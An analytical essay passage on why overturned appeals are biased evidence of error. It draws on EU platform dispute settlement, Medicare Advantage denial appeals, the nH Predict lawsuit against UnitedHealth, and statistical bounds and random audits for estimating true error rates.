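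| Dispute | Decisions | Reviewed | Overturned, reviewed cases only | Overturned, counting defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | about 5,200 | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 98% |
| Content removed | about 1,800 | 591 | 52% | about 84% |
| Content left up | about 3,200 | 2,160 | 63% | about 75% |

(The number of suspension decisions is what remains after subtracting the other two groups, and it includes a few disputes about pages and groups.)

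To review a suspension, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that allegedly broke the rules. Some platforms say they cannot find it. Others send only the user's profile bio, or argue that the Act does not cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing forbidden content. YouTube supplied nothing in most of its first 343 disputes. The Sun's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* quotes a spokesperson who attributed this to a lack of privacy safeguards at the Centre. None of these explanations bears on whether the original decision was right. YouTube and the Centre have since agreed terms for sharing data.

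A default decision is therefore a remedy for the user, and an engineer can learn nothing about the content from it. Treating defaults as proof of error would produce about 5,000 labels marking suspensions as wrongful. If the missing cases resembled the reviewed ones, about 3,300 of those labels would be false.

The 59% figure is also biased. The Centre's staff can open the link themselves when a disputed post is still online, so about three-quarters of the reviewed cases concern posts that platforms left up. Roughly half of all reviewed cases concern posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up, and three campaigning organisations brought more than a thousand of the reviewed cases. If the missing cases had gone the same way as reviewed cases of the same type, the overall overturn rate would have been about 47%. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere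 from 17%, if staff would have upheld the platform's decision in every missing case, to 88%, if they would have overturned every one.

Platforms also lose some cases because information is missing at User Rights, a certified dispute settlement body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in 2025 User Rights found against the platform in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it examined the substance. Eder and Russo work at User Rights. In disputes over restricted content that the platform was supposed to hand over, 66% of decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the complainant.

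Defaults may also explain a jump in the EU-wide totals. For Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the European Commission counted 52% of out-of-court cases closed in the first half of 2025 as overturned. For the second half, Maynard found that 85.5% of 7,770 decided disputes had gone against the platform, and suggested that stronger cases are more likely to reach this stage or that platforms judge themselves too generously. But Appeals Centre Europe only began accepting suspension disputes in June 2025, and a surge in default decisions could have caused the jump without any change in moderation quality.

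### What an overturned decision says about the content

An overturned removal means that the post was allowed. If the platform had left the post up, overturning that decision means the opposite. With 1 for "breaks the rule" and 0 for "allowed", the Centre's reviewed cases about posts produce these labels:

| Platform's decision | Overturned | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the post | 306 cases, label 0 | 285 cases, label 1 |
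| Left the post up | 1,350 cases, label 1 | 810 cases, label 0 |

A script that took every reversal as evidence of excessive removal would get 1,350 labels backwards. Which error looks more common also depends on whether the outcomes come from the Centre or from the platforms' own complaint systems. On Facebook in the first half of 2025, people who complained that a reported post was still up succeeded about 10% of the time. At the Centre, such complaints about Facebook succeeded in 55% of reviewed cases. The Centre handles a tiny and unusual share of disputes, so the gap doesn't prove that Facebook's reviewers are wrong, but a classifier trained on one set of outcomes would behave very differently from one trained on the other.

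Each label also applies to a particular rule. In March 2026 the non-profit International Media Support disputed TikTok's decision to leave up a video that put an artificial voice over real news footage to spread a story about Russian missiles. It had complained under TikTok's misinformation policy. The Centre overturned the decision because the video broke a different policy, on AI-generated content. The ruling makes the video a positive example for a classifier that detects AI-generated content, but it doesn't establish whether the video was misinformation under TikTok's definition.

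A ruling on a suspended account usually concerns one post. After a Romanian user lost a TikTok account over alleged hate speech, the Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended restoring the post and removing the resulting "strike". This gives the hate speech classifier a label of 0 for the post. Whether the suspension was justified depends on the account's other strikes, which the Centre did not review.

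### A code for each kind of reversal

The reviewer knows why a decision changed, and is best placed to record it at the time. The US Social Security Administration, for example, codes the reasons why its appeals body sends disability cases back. Six codes would cover most reversals on platforms:

| Code | Was the original decision wrong on the facts and rules of the time? | Label for training |
|---|---|---|
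| Rule misapplied | Yes | The corrected answer |
| New facts supplied | Not on the original file | The corrected answer, but only with the new facts in the input |
| Exception granted | No | "Breaks the rule", with the exception recorded separately |
| Rule since changed | No | The corrected answer, for the new rule only |
| Procedural win | Unknown | None |
| Goodwill reversal | Unknown | None |

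The most useful reversals are those where the platform misapplied its own rule. In December 2025 a Czech photographer contested Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required. The Centre overturned the removal and recommended showing the picture only to adults, and Meta restored it three months later. The picture should be labelled "adults only", because a model trained on the label "allowed" could learn to show such pictures to children.

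**New facts supplied.** The toy seller's certificate belongs here. A model should learn to approve the listing when given the certificate as well, but should still remove it when given only the original listing. Reviewers can use this code only if people can submit evidence. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission has provisionally found that Meta's appeals process makes it difficult for users to explain why they disagree or to back up their case. Meta denies any breach. If an appeal form had no room for evidence, new facts would seem rare even if they often mattered.

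**Exception granted.** In 2016 Facebook removed Nick Ut's photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it after protests in Norway because of its historical importance. The photograph still fell under the ban on pictures of naked children. Labelling it 0 (allowed) would weaken a classifier that has to catch such pictures, so the label should stay at 1 (violating), with a separate instruction to leave this image alone. By contrast, Facebook's written rules already allowed the breast cancer post from Brazil, so its removal was a mistake in applying them.

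An appeal can succeed because the rule changed after the post was removed. In January 2025, Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. If a classifier removed a post in December and a reviewer restored it in February because the rules had changed, the classifier had not made a mistake. The outcome is a good label for a model that applies the new rules, but a bad one for measuring the old model's accuracy. Each record therefore needs the date or version of the rule that the reviewer applied.

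The **procedural win** code covers all 7,378 of the Centre's default decisions. It would also cover a reversal made because the platform had failed to give reasons.

**Goodwill reversal.** User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform at the start of a case, and the platform can reverse its decision before a ruling. These "immediate remedies" made up 35.8% of its completed cases overall, but more than half at one platform and around 2% at another. A platform may be admitting a mistake or may find it cheaper to give in, and the outcome alone doesn't show which. If the platform says what error it made, as Facebook did in the breast cancer case, the reviewer can use the first code instead.

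Some reversals will be hard to code. When a reviewer decides that a post flagged as a threat was a joke, the classifier may have misread the post, or the reviewer may have relied on something the user explained in the appeal. If the case file doesn't show which happened, leaving the case out of training is safer than guessing, because it loses only one example, while a wrong code adds a false one.

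The platform's response to a ruling needs a separate field from the ruling itself. Eder and colleagues report that 64.9% of the content in User Rights' cases ended up handled as the body had recommended, including cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and around 13% across Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms acted on its decisions in disputes brought by the three campaigning organisations. If a platform's database stores only a post's final status, a post that the Centre found to be hate speech but the platform left up will appear as allowed.

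The Centre can be wrong, since it interprets rules that the platform wrote, and the platform may have a good reason to read them differently. But a platform that rejects a ruling without explanation, or doesn't respond, gives no reason to prefer its answer. More reviewers should examine a disputed ruling like this before either answer is used as a training label.

### When reviewers disagree

Some reversals coded as misapplied rules only show that two people read the rule differently. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which moderators judged comments from large Reddit forums. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of comments in one study and 23% in the other. Their judgments differed from the forums' original decisions 26% and 28% of the time, respectively. No one had appealed or supplied new facts, so an overturn rate of about 25% could come entirely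 from differences between reviewers.

Suppose a share q of all qualified reviewers would say that a post breaks the rule. Two reviewers picked at random then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). If q is 0.9, they disagree 18% of the time. A single reviewer gives the minority answer 10% of the time, and a majority vote of three reviewers gives it only 2.8% of the time. If q is 0.6, those last two figures rise to 40% and 35%. Panels therefore correct occasional minority judgments when most reviewers agree, but they help little when reviewers are almost evenly split.

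Venire is a tool for choosing which cases to send to a panel, since sending every case would take a lot of moderators' time. It uses a language model trained on past decisions to predict how each moderator on a team would vote. Koshy and colleagues tested it by simulation on comments that five people had each rated for toxicity. The best method picked the cases in which the first reviewer's decision was furthest from the predicted majority. Sending just over 30% of cases to a panel this way made the final decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. Picking the cases with the most predicted disagreement did not seem to improve consistency.

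A second test was closer to real moderation. The researchers paid 34 online workers to apply a forum's actual rule against rudeness, and gave the model only one judgment for each training comment, as in an ordinary moderation log. Getting the same benefit then required panels on about 60% of cases. The model was 62% accurate at predicting which comments would divide people, about as accurate as the workers themselves.

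In both tests, a decision counted as consistent if it matched the majority of the raters, and a majority can misread a rule. Still, the method would suit appeals. A platform could send any ruling that conflicts with the predicted majority to two more reviewers before using it as a label. It could also train on the votes themselves. If two of three reviewers find a violation, the label becomes 0.67 instead of 1, and training no longer pushes the classifier towards certainty about a post that reviewers disagree on.

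### Appeals that the user loses

Reversals alone make a one-sided training set. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 229 removals under platforms' nudity rules, overturning 111 and upholding 118. A classifier trained only on the reversals would have 111 pictures, all labelled as allowed, and would learn to leave similar ones up. The upheld removals add examples of what the rule still prohibits. They are also harder and more informative examples than most of the pictures a platform removes, because someone thought the removal was worth disputing.

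A lost appeal is good evidence only if a reviewer considered it properly. When material is missing, the Centre rules for the user. Inside a platform, the bias favours the original decision, which stands when nobody examines the complaint. The median time to decide a complaint on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours in the first half of 2025. That may be long enough to spot an obvious mistake, but it leaves little time to gather evidence.

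Upheld cases therefore need at least two codes. "Upheld on review" confirms the original label. "Closed without review" covers withdrawn, late and inadmissible complaints, and gives no label. The second group can be large. User Rights declared 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside the scope of the Act.

Platforms also turn some people away before they can complain. Maynard counts 1.5 million suspensions from YouTube's complaint system for manifestly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025. YouTube's low reversal rate may mean that its decisions are sound, its users complain freely or its reviewers seldom change their minds. Labeling every upheld decision as correct in a training set means assuming the first explanation until someone reviews a sample of those decisions again.

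### When a model decides the appeal

All these labels depend on a reviewer who can notice the model's mistakes. Rerunning the same model will usually produce the same answer. If the platform records that as an upheld decision and trains on it, the model becomes more confident in the original error.

A different model can cause the same trouble if it learned from the same data. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and the platform was wrong in 200 cases. Human reviewers catch 80% of the errors and mistakenly reverse 5% of the correct decisions:

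0.80 × 200 + 0.05 × 800 = 200 reversals, an overturn rate of 20%

The platform replaces them with a second model that shares most of the first one's blind spots. It catches 20% of the errors and mistakenly reverses 2% of the correct decisions:

0.20 × 200 + 0.02 × 800 = 56 reversals, an overturn rate of 5.6%

The platform made the same 200 mistakes, but moderation would seem to have improved to anyone watching the overturn rate. The number of mistakes that enter the training set as confirmed decisions has risen from 40 to 160.

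The Digital Services Act forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone, but a human reviewer does not guarantee an independent answer. In a later part of the Venire study, six moderators tried the tool on real comments with its predictions available. Most said the predictions affected whether they called for a panel more than how they voted, but one said that when unsure they would probably go with a confident prediction. A label produced that way is recorded as a human judgment but repeats the model's output. This is most likely to happen in difficult cases, where an independent opinion is most useful.

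Published records don't show how often this happens. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summary reports but classed none of their individual decisions as fully automated. X reported that nearly all of its decisions involved no automation, even though it made them almost as soon as the content appeared. If outsiders can't tell whether software made the original decision, they are unlikely to find out how much it influenced the appeal.

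A platform can check this by sending a random share of appeals to reviewers who see neither the original decision nor the model's score, and comparing their answers with those of the usual process. If the blind reviewers reverse 20% and the usual process reverses 6%, much of the difference is probably deference to the software. Reviewers can also record their own answer before they see a prediction. Venire similarly hides other moderators' votes on a case from each moderator until they have voted.

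Models could still be useful in appeals. A large language model that reads the written policy and the user's explanation might well catch mistakes by a small image classifier that was given neither. The benefit depends on whether the two make different mistakes, which a platform can test on cases that independent reviewers have already settled. Until it has done so, it should keep appeals decided by a model out of the training data, whether they succeeded or failed.

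Meta describes a way to use appeals that relies less on individual rulings. Its engineers track how many people appeal a classifier's decisions and how often they win. If either figure looks abnormal, the engineers may send a sample of the classifier's recent decisions to human reviewers, who judge the content afresh and label it, including posts that no one appealed.

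## Who appeals, who does not, and which errors nobody contests

Most people who receive an adverse decision never appeal it, so appeal files cover only a minority of these decisions. Data from Medicare Advantage, the private US health plans for older people, show how large the gap between denials and appeals can be. The insurers often require prior authorisation, or approval before they will pay for a treatment, and they report to the government how many requests they deny, how many denials patients or their doctors appeal, and how many appeals succeed.

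According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those (about 380,000, or 9% of all denials). Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials, and the figures do not show how many of those were wrong.

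The figures also don show why denials were overturned. KFF notes that a high overturn rate raises doubts about the original denials, but that the first request may have lacked the required documents. Patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS, while the overturn rate ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Insurers report totals for each Medicare contract, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who appealed were richer, healthier or better supported than those who didn't.

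The drop in the overturn rate from 80.7% to 67% in 2025 is not evidence that insurers became less willing to reverse themselves. The 2025 figure, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. Weighting alone can make a big difference. Suppose two insurers each have a million members, and one reverses 400 of 1,000 appeals while the other reverses 8,100 of 9,000. The average weighted by enrolment is 65%, but the two together reversed 85% of appeals.

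### Care after a hospital stay

National totals also hide differences between kinds of care. In 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published two reports on requests that 19 insurers decided in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions, and rehabilitation facilities, which treat people recovering from strokes, among others. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

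| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversals per 1,000 requests | Unappealed denials per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 84 | 416 |
| Rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 72 | 373 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 21 | 98 |

Appeals reverse four times as many denials per 1,000 requests for long-term hospitals as for nursing facilities, because insurers deny a much larger share of long-term hospital requests. But most long-term hospital appeals fail, so a search for mistakes by overturn rate would start with nursing facilities, where appeals succeed more often.

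KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) offers two explanations for the 95% figure. Insurers may routinely deny nursing care that they ought to approve. Or they may expect few appeals and prefer to give in when they receive one, because losing the automatic independent review that would otherwise follow lowers the plan's star rating, a government quality score. If the second explanation is right, many of these are goodwill reversals, which provide no training label.

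Fear of independent review can't be the whole explanation, because the same review applies to denials of long-term hospital care and rehabilitation, most of which insurers uphold. Cost might account for the difference. KFF cites average payments in traditional Medicare of $16,000 for a nursing stay, $24,000 for rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term hospital, so nursing cases are the cheapest to concede. Other insurance markets also give the second reading some support. Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplaces have no automatic outside review, and KFF found overturn rates there of 47% and 43%. HHS OIG has suggested that automatic review may explain part of this gap, but for a different reason, which is that it gives Medicare Advantage insurers an incentive to examine their denials closely on appeal. If so, their reversals would be more reliable evidence of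 error.

Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals* reports that only 3% of appeals to outside reviewers, the second level of appeal, succeeded. One would expect such a low rate if insurers had already conceded the cases they were likely to lose. They might have conceded because those denials were wrong or because fighting them was not worth the risk, and the outside reviewers' rulings don't show which.

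HHS OIG concludes that insurers initially denied some patients necessary nursing care, and it worries about the denials that nobody appealed. According to Connole, AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objects that the reports ignore wide variations in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. Those variations could justify some denials, but they don't explain why insurers reversed nearly all the challenged nursing denials.

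### The "90% error rate"

The best-known attempt to judge an algorithm by its overturn rate concerns nH Predict, naviHealth's tool for estimating how long a patient will need care. In November 2023, the estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that the company used the model to deny care while knowing that it had a "90% error rate". They based this figure on a belief that over 90% of denials were reversed, in internal appeals or by federal administrative judges. Potter (2026) points out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that this percentage covers only the denials people challenged.

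The appeal rate in the same complaint is about 0.2%. Together, the two figures mean that patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18 of those appeals. The other 9,980 denials go unexamined, so even if every reversal proved an error, the error rate among all denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 0.2% is also doubtful, because the plaintiffs took it from a KFF study of ACA marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance.

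A reversed denial may not mean the model was wrong. The model's error is most naturally measured as the difference between the days it predicted and the days the patient needed. UnitedHealth says the model is only a guide, according to Becker's in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial*. The plaintiffs allege that managers set targets to keep nursing stays within 1% of the predicted days and disciplined staff who departed from the predictions. If they can prove this, the prediction and the coverage decision were nearly the same, and a reversal would be evidence against both. Otherwise, even an accurate overturn rate would measure the insurer's decisions rather than the model's predictions.

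The phrase "error rate" also suggests a share of all the system's decisions. HHS OIG found that naviHealth handled half of the nursing admission requests and denied 14% of those it handled. Insurers later overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. Even if every denial had been wrong and every approval right, naviHealth would have made the wrong decision in only 14% of cases, far below 90%.

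The 97% overturn rate is better supported than the figure in the lawsuit, though it covers only one month of admission requests, and the inspector general's summary does not mention nH Predict. UnitedHealth's rate was 99.7%, according to Becker's in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Rates this high justify reviewing the initial decisions, including a sample of the denials nobody appealed, because denials that are almost always overturned on appeal are either badly made or badly documented.

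The lawsuit may not establish how accurate the model is. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the 90% claim and adds that insurers reverse over 80% of appealed prior authorisation denials. UnitedHealth Group's *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) denies the allegations and objects that the 90% figure appears to relate to the whole market. In February 2025, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The two surviving claims concern the insurance contract, in which UnitedHealthcare stated that its clinical staff and physicians made the decisions.

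None of the plaintiffs had completed the appeals process, which patients must normally do before suing. The judge excused them because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that reached the final stages in order to end the process there. He assumed for that ruling that the allegations were true. If they are, these practices also distort the appeal record. A patient who repeatedly wins and is denied again adds several successful appeals, while a claim paid late in the process never receives a final decision.

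In March 2026 the court's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and how the company oversees it, but not its data, rules or source code. The magistrate judge accepted that the company does not use the tool for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals, and left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions. In August the two sides were still arguing over a late attempt to add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

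### Where people drop out

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat described how disputes arise in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81). A person must first recognise an experience as harmful (naming), then hold somebody else responsible for it (blaming), and then ask that party for a remedy (claiming). A dispute begins only when the other party refuses. People can stop at any point, and those who stop earlier leave less evidence.

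Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing facility after about 19 days and wrote that more days there were "not medically necessary". His family knew that he was still weak, held the insurer responsible and appealed, without success. A patient living alone might have read the same letter as good news about his recovery and not recognized the problem, which is a failure of "naming". Another might have blamed the facility, or blamed the insurer but been too ill to appeal.

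Miller and Sarat measured the later steps in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1980–81), using a survey of about 5,000 American households. For every 1,000 grievances, people made 718 claims, of which 449 became disputes. They consulted a lawyer in 103 cases and went to court in 50. For discrimination, they made only 294 claims per 1,000 grievances, so more than two-thirds of the people who believed they had been discriminated against never raised it with the party they held responsible. Because the survey starts with grievances, it leaves out everyone who dropped out at naming or blaming.

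Modest differences at each step multiply. Suppose insurers wrongly deny care to 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group 80% realise that the denial harms them, 70% of those blame the insurer and 50% of those appeal:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, or 280 appeals

In the second group the shares are 60%, 50% and 30%:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 90 appeals

These results are appeal propensities, meaning the probability that a person with given characteristics appeals a given decision. The insurer harmed both groups equally, but its files contain three times as many complaints from the first group.

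Research on administrative burden helps explain why the shares differ. Herd and Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide the burdens of dealing with an authority into learning what one is entitled to, completing the paperwork, and enduring the stress and stigma of the process. The first alone stops many people. Gupta, Collins and colleagues surveyed insured Americans for *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers in the U.S.* (2024) and found that fewer than half of those who had received a bill they thought their plan should have covered had challenged it. The most common reason for not challenging a bill was uncertainty about the right to do so, particularly among younger people and those with low incomes.

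Survey answers can't show what would have happened if the process had been easier. Deshpande and Li's *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) provides closer evidence by measuring the effects of closing local US Social Security Administration offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% and the number of recipients fell by 16%. The effects were largest among people with little education and moderately severe conditions. Recipients fell by more than applications, so the closures disproportionately discouraged people who would have qualified. These were first applications, not appeals, but an appeal requires similar paperwork from the same people, often when they are in worse health.

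In Medicare Advantage, doctors and hospitals can appeal for their patients. This helps people who could not manage an appeal themselves, but it makes the record of appeals depend on which hospitals have enough staff to file them.

### Measuring silence in city complaint lines

City governments have a similar problem with the phone lines and apps on which residents report fallen trees and potholes. If one neighbourhood sends in few reports, it may have few fallen trees or few people who report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-Reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) uses duplicate reports to separate these explanations. Once somebody has reported a fallen tree, the city knows that it exists, and the number of further reports about it before a crew arrives shows how readily people in that area report what they see.

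Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported trees, and each tree lies there for ten days after the first report. The first neighbourhood sends 200 duplicates and the second 50. The reporting rates per tree are then:

200 / (100 × 10) = 0.2 a day and 50 / (100 × 10) = 0.05 a day

If reports arrive at random at a steady rate, the average wait for a first report is one divided by that rate, or 5 days in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. The chance that nobody reports a tree within ten days is e^(−0.2 × 10) = 14% in the first and e^(−0.05 × 10) = 61% in the second. These estimates would be too low if residents stayed quiet because they assumed a neighbour had already called.

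Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and over 900,000 reports to two Chicago departments. Reporting rates differed substantially between neighbourhoods even for incidents of the same kind and severity. A city that sent crews to the areas with the most reports would therefore neglect areas with equally serious problems but lower reporting rates.

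When the same mistake affects many people, the share who appeal could directly measure how likely people are to contest it. For example, Meta's software removed every copy of the same Colombian cartoon, so the error was identical for every affected user. An agency that discovers a faulty rule could similarly count how many of the people the rule harmed had complained before the discovery. This method does not suit insurance denials, because each usually concerns one patient.

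### Do the strongest cases come forward?

None of this proves that the majority who did not appeal suffered errors as often as those who did. The effort of appealing may filter out weak and trivial cases, as TSPA's guide for moderators suggests. *Bias in Smart City Governance* (Kontokosta and Hong, 2021), a study of Kansas City's complaint line, provides some support for this. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report nuisances but gave priority to more serious problems. If appeals work like this, they reveal the worst errors first, and the error rate among uncontested decisions is lower than the overturn rate.

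The figures for care after a hospital stay fit this argument, since the category where the fewest people appeal has the highest success rate. Traditional Medicare partly fits too. In 2022, according to KFF, patients and providers appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. But hospital outpatient services had both a low appeal rate (6.6%) and a low success rate (22.2%), and Kaiser had the lowest appeal and success rates among the Medicare Advantage insurers.

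A simple model shows why the pattern is unreliable. Suppose a person appeals when p × V > c, where p is the chance of winning, V is the value of the care and c is the burden of appealing, expressed in money. If the burden is $4,000, a patient seeking a $16,000 nursing stay appeals when the chance of winning is above 25%. For a $43,000 stay in a long-term hospital, the threshold falls to about 9%. People therefore appeal weaker cases when the care is worth more, which could explain why more long-term hospital denials are appealed and fewer of those appeals succeed.

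The burden of appealing also differs from person to person. For a patient with memory problems and no family, it might be equivalent to $12,000, so appealing over the same nursing stay would be worthwhile only with a chance of winning above 75%. That patient wouldn't appeal with a 60% chance, while a healthier patient would with a 30% chance. The stronger cases are the ones appealed when people find appealing equally hard, but when some find it harder than others, weaker cases can be appealed while stronger ones are not. Which effect is larger can't be determined from overturn rates alone. Somebody has to examine denials that nobody appealed, as HHS OIG did with a random sample in 2022.

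### Errors that no appeal can reveal

Some mistakes would go unappealed even if appealing were effortless. Approvals are the largest group of decisions that produce no appeals. Medicare Advantage insurers fully approved 48.7 million requests in 2024, and patients had no reason to contest any that were wrongly approved. Appeals can turn a denial into an approval but never the reverse, so a model corrected only by successful appeals learns to approve more, whether or not it was too strict to begin with. Social media platforms are a partial exception, because people who report a post can complain when it stays up.

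Other errors harm someone who has no standing to object. If an insurer ends a nursing stay too early, a daughter may have to give up work to look after her father. She can help him appeal over his care, but not over her lost wages. Delays also spread costs to others. According to KFF's account of the inspector general's findings, an initial denial delayed the requested care by five to six days on average. Patients often spend that time in hospital, and the Medicare Rights Center points out that these extra days can raise costs for hospitals and the Medicare programme. If the patient eventually wins, the file contains the corrected decision but no record of those costs.

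People can also suffer a harm without recognising it. About 27% of the denials in 2024 were partial. KFF gives the example of an insurer that approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. A patient who is still limping after the tenth may blame the limp on age. To find such errors, an insurer would have to track patients' recovery after treatment and compare those who received everything their doctors requested with similar patients who did not.

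Some people never learn that an automated system contributed to a decision about them. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that UnitedHealth rarely, if ever, shows patients or doctors the tool's reports, and that staff refuse requests for them, saying the information is proprietary. A patient may therefore contest the end of payment without knowing that a prediction played any part in it. A job applicant whom hiring software ranks 300th may hear nothing. And a doctor who has seen an insurer refuse the same treatment many times may stop requesting it. There is then no denial to appeal, and the insurer's denial rate falls.

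## Estimating the true error rate from appeals and random audits

According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed about 115 of every 1,000 requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2024, and won about 93 of those appeals. Nobody appealed the other 885 denials. If every appeal ruling was right, the 93 reversed denials were wrong and the 22 upheld ones were correct. The total number of wrong denials per 1,000 would then be between 93, if every unappealed denial was correct, and 978, if every one was wrong.

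### What the appeals establish on their own

Economists call this range a worst-case bound. It contains every value that fits the data when one assumes nothing about the missing cases. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the method, which he has developed since 1989. Setting the error rate among unappealed denials first to 0 and then to 1 gives the two ends of the range for P(E | D), the error rate among all adverse decisions:

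P(E | A) × P(A | D) ≤ P(E | D) ≤ P(E | A) × P(A | D) + P(not A | D)

0.807 × 0.115 = 0.093 and 0.093 + 0.885 = 0.978

The width of the range equals the share of decisions that nobody appealed. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow it, so all 4.1 million denials from 2024 give the same range as 1,000. A higher appeal rate narrows it, but slowly. HHS OIG found that people appealed 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities and won 95% of those appeals, which gives a range of 171 to 991 per 1,000 denials. Even this range can't be calculated from the figures that insurers had to post for 2025, because KFF notes that they need not include the number of appeals.

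Anyone who wants a narrower range has to assume something about the denials that nobody appealed:

| Assumption about unappealed denials | Wrong denials per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 93 to 978 |
| Wrong no more often than appealed ones | 93 to 807 |
| Wrong at least as often as appealed ones | 807 to 978 |
| Wrong between a tenth and half as often | 164 to 450 |
| Wrong exactly as often | 807 |

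*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) addresses the same problem for people who had not taken a test. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so the results alone put almost no limits on the infection rate. Because people generally needed symptoms or contact with an infected person to get a test, Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. After allowing for false negatives, they put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%.

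The same assumption is harder to defend for appeals. Symptoms made people more likely to get a test, but illness or isolation can stop someone with a strong case from appealing. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) also limits how selective testing could have been. The row with "between a tenth and half as often" applies that idea to appeals, but the two limits are illustrative.

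The last row depends on the assumption that the missing cases are "missing at random", meaning that whether someone appealed had nothing to do with whether the denial was wrong. This assumption gives a single number, but it implies that insurers wrongly denied 3.3 million requests in 2024. Anyone who quotes an overturn rate as an error rate is making the same assumption. Manski thinks it is rarely credible outside well-run randomised experiments. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

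A range from 9% to 98% is too wide to guide most decisions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and abandoned them because they were often very conservative. The bounds still show where better evidence would help most. If 40% of the upheld denials were wrong, the top of the range would rise by only 9 denials. If half the reversals reflected missing paperwork, the bottom would fall by about 46. The 885 unappealed denials create far more uncertainty, so an insurer would learn most by reviewing some of those.

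### A random audit of denials

HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes a random audit, in which experts review randomly chosen decisions, whether or not anyone appealed them. The auditors sampled 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued from 1 to 7 June 2019, three of which proved ineligible for the audit. Coding experts checked the requests against Medicare's coverage rules, and a physician read the records when the answer depended on medical need.

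The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. The true figure may be slightly higher, because a single physician could confirm that a service was unnecessary, but a panel of three had to agree that it was necessary.

One of the wrongly denied requests was for a $154 chest scan for a 68-year-old smoker with a history of lung nodules. The insurer had asked for earlier scan results and refused the request when they didn't arrive within a week. The panel found that the file already contained enough evidence. Three months later the insurer had not reversed the denial. Insurers had reversed every appealed wrongful denial in the sample, so apparently nobody had appealed this one, and appeal records would not have revealed the error.

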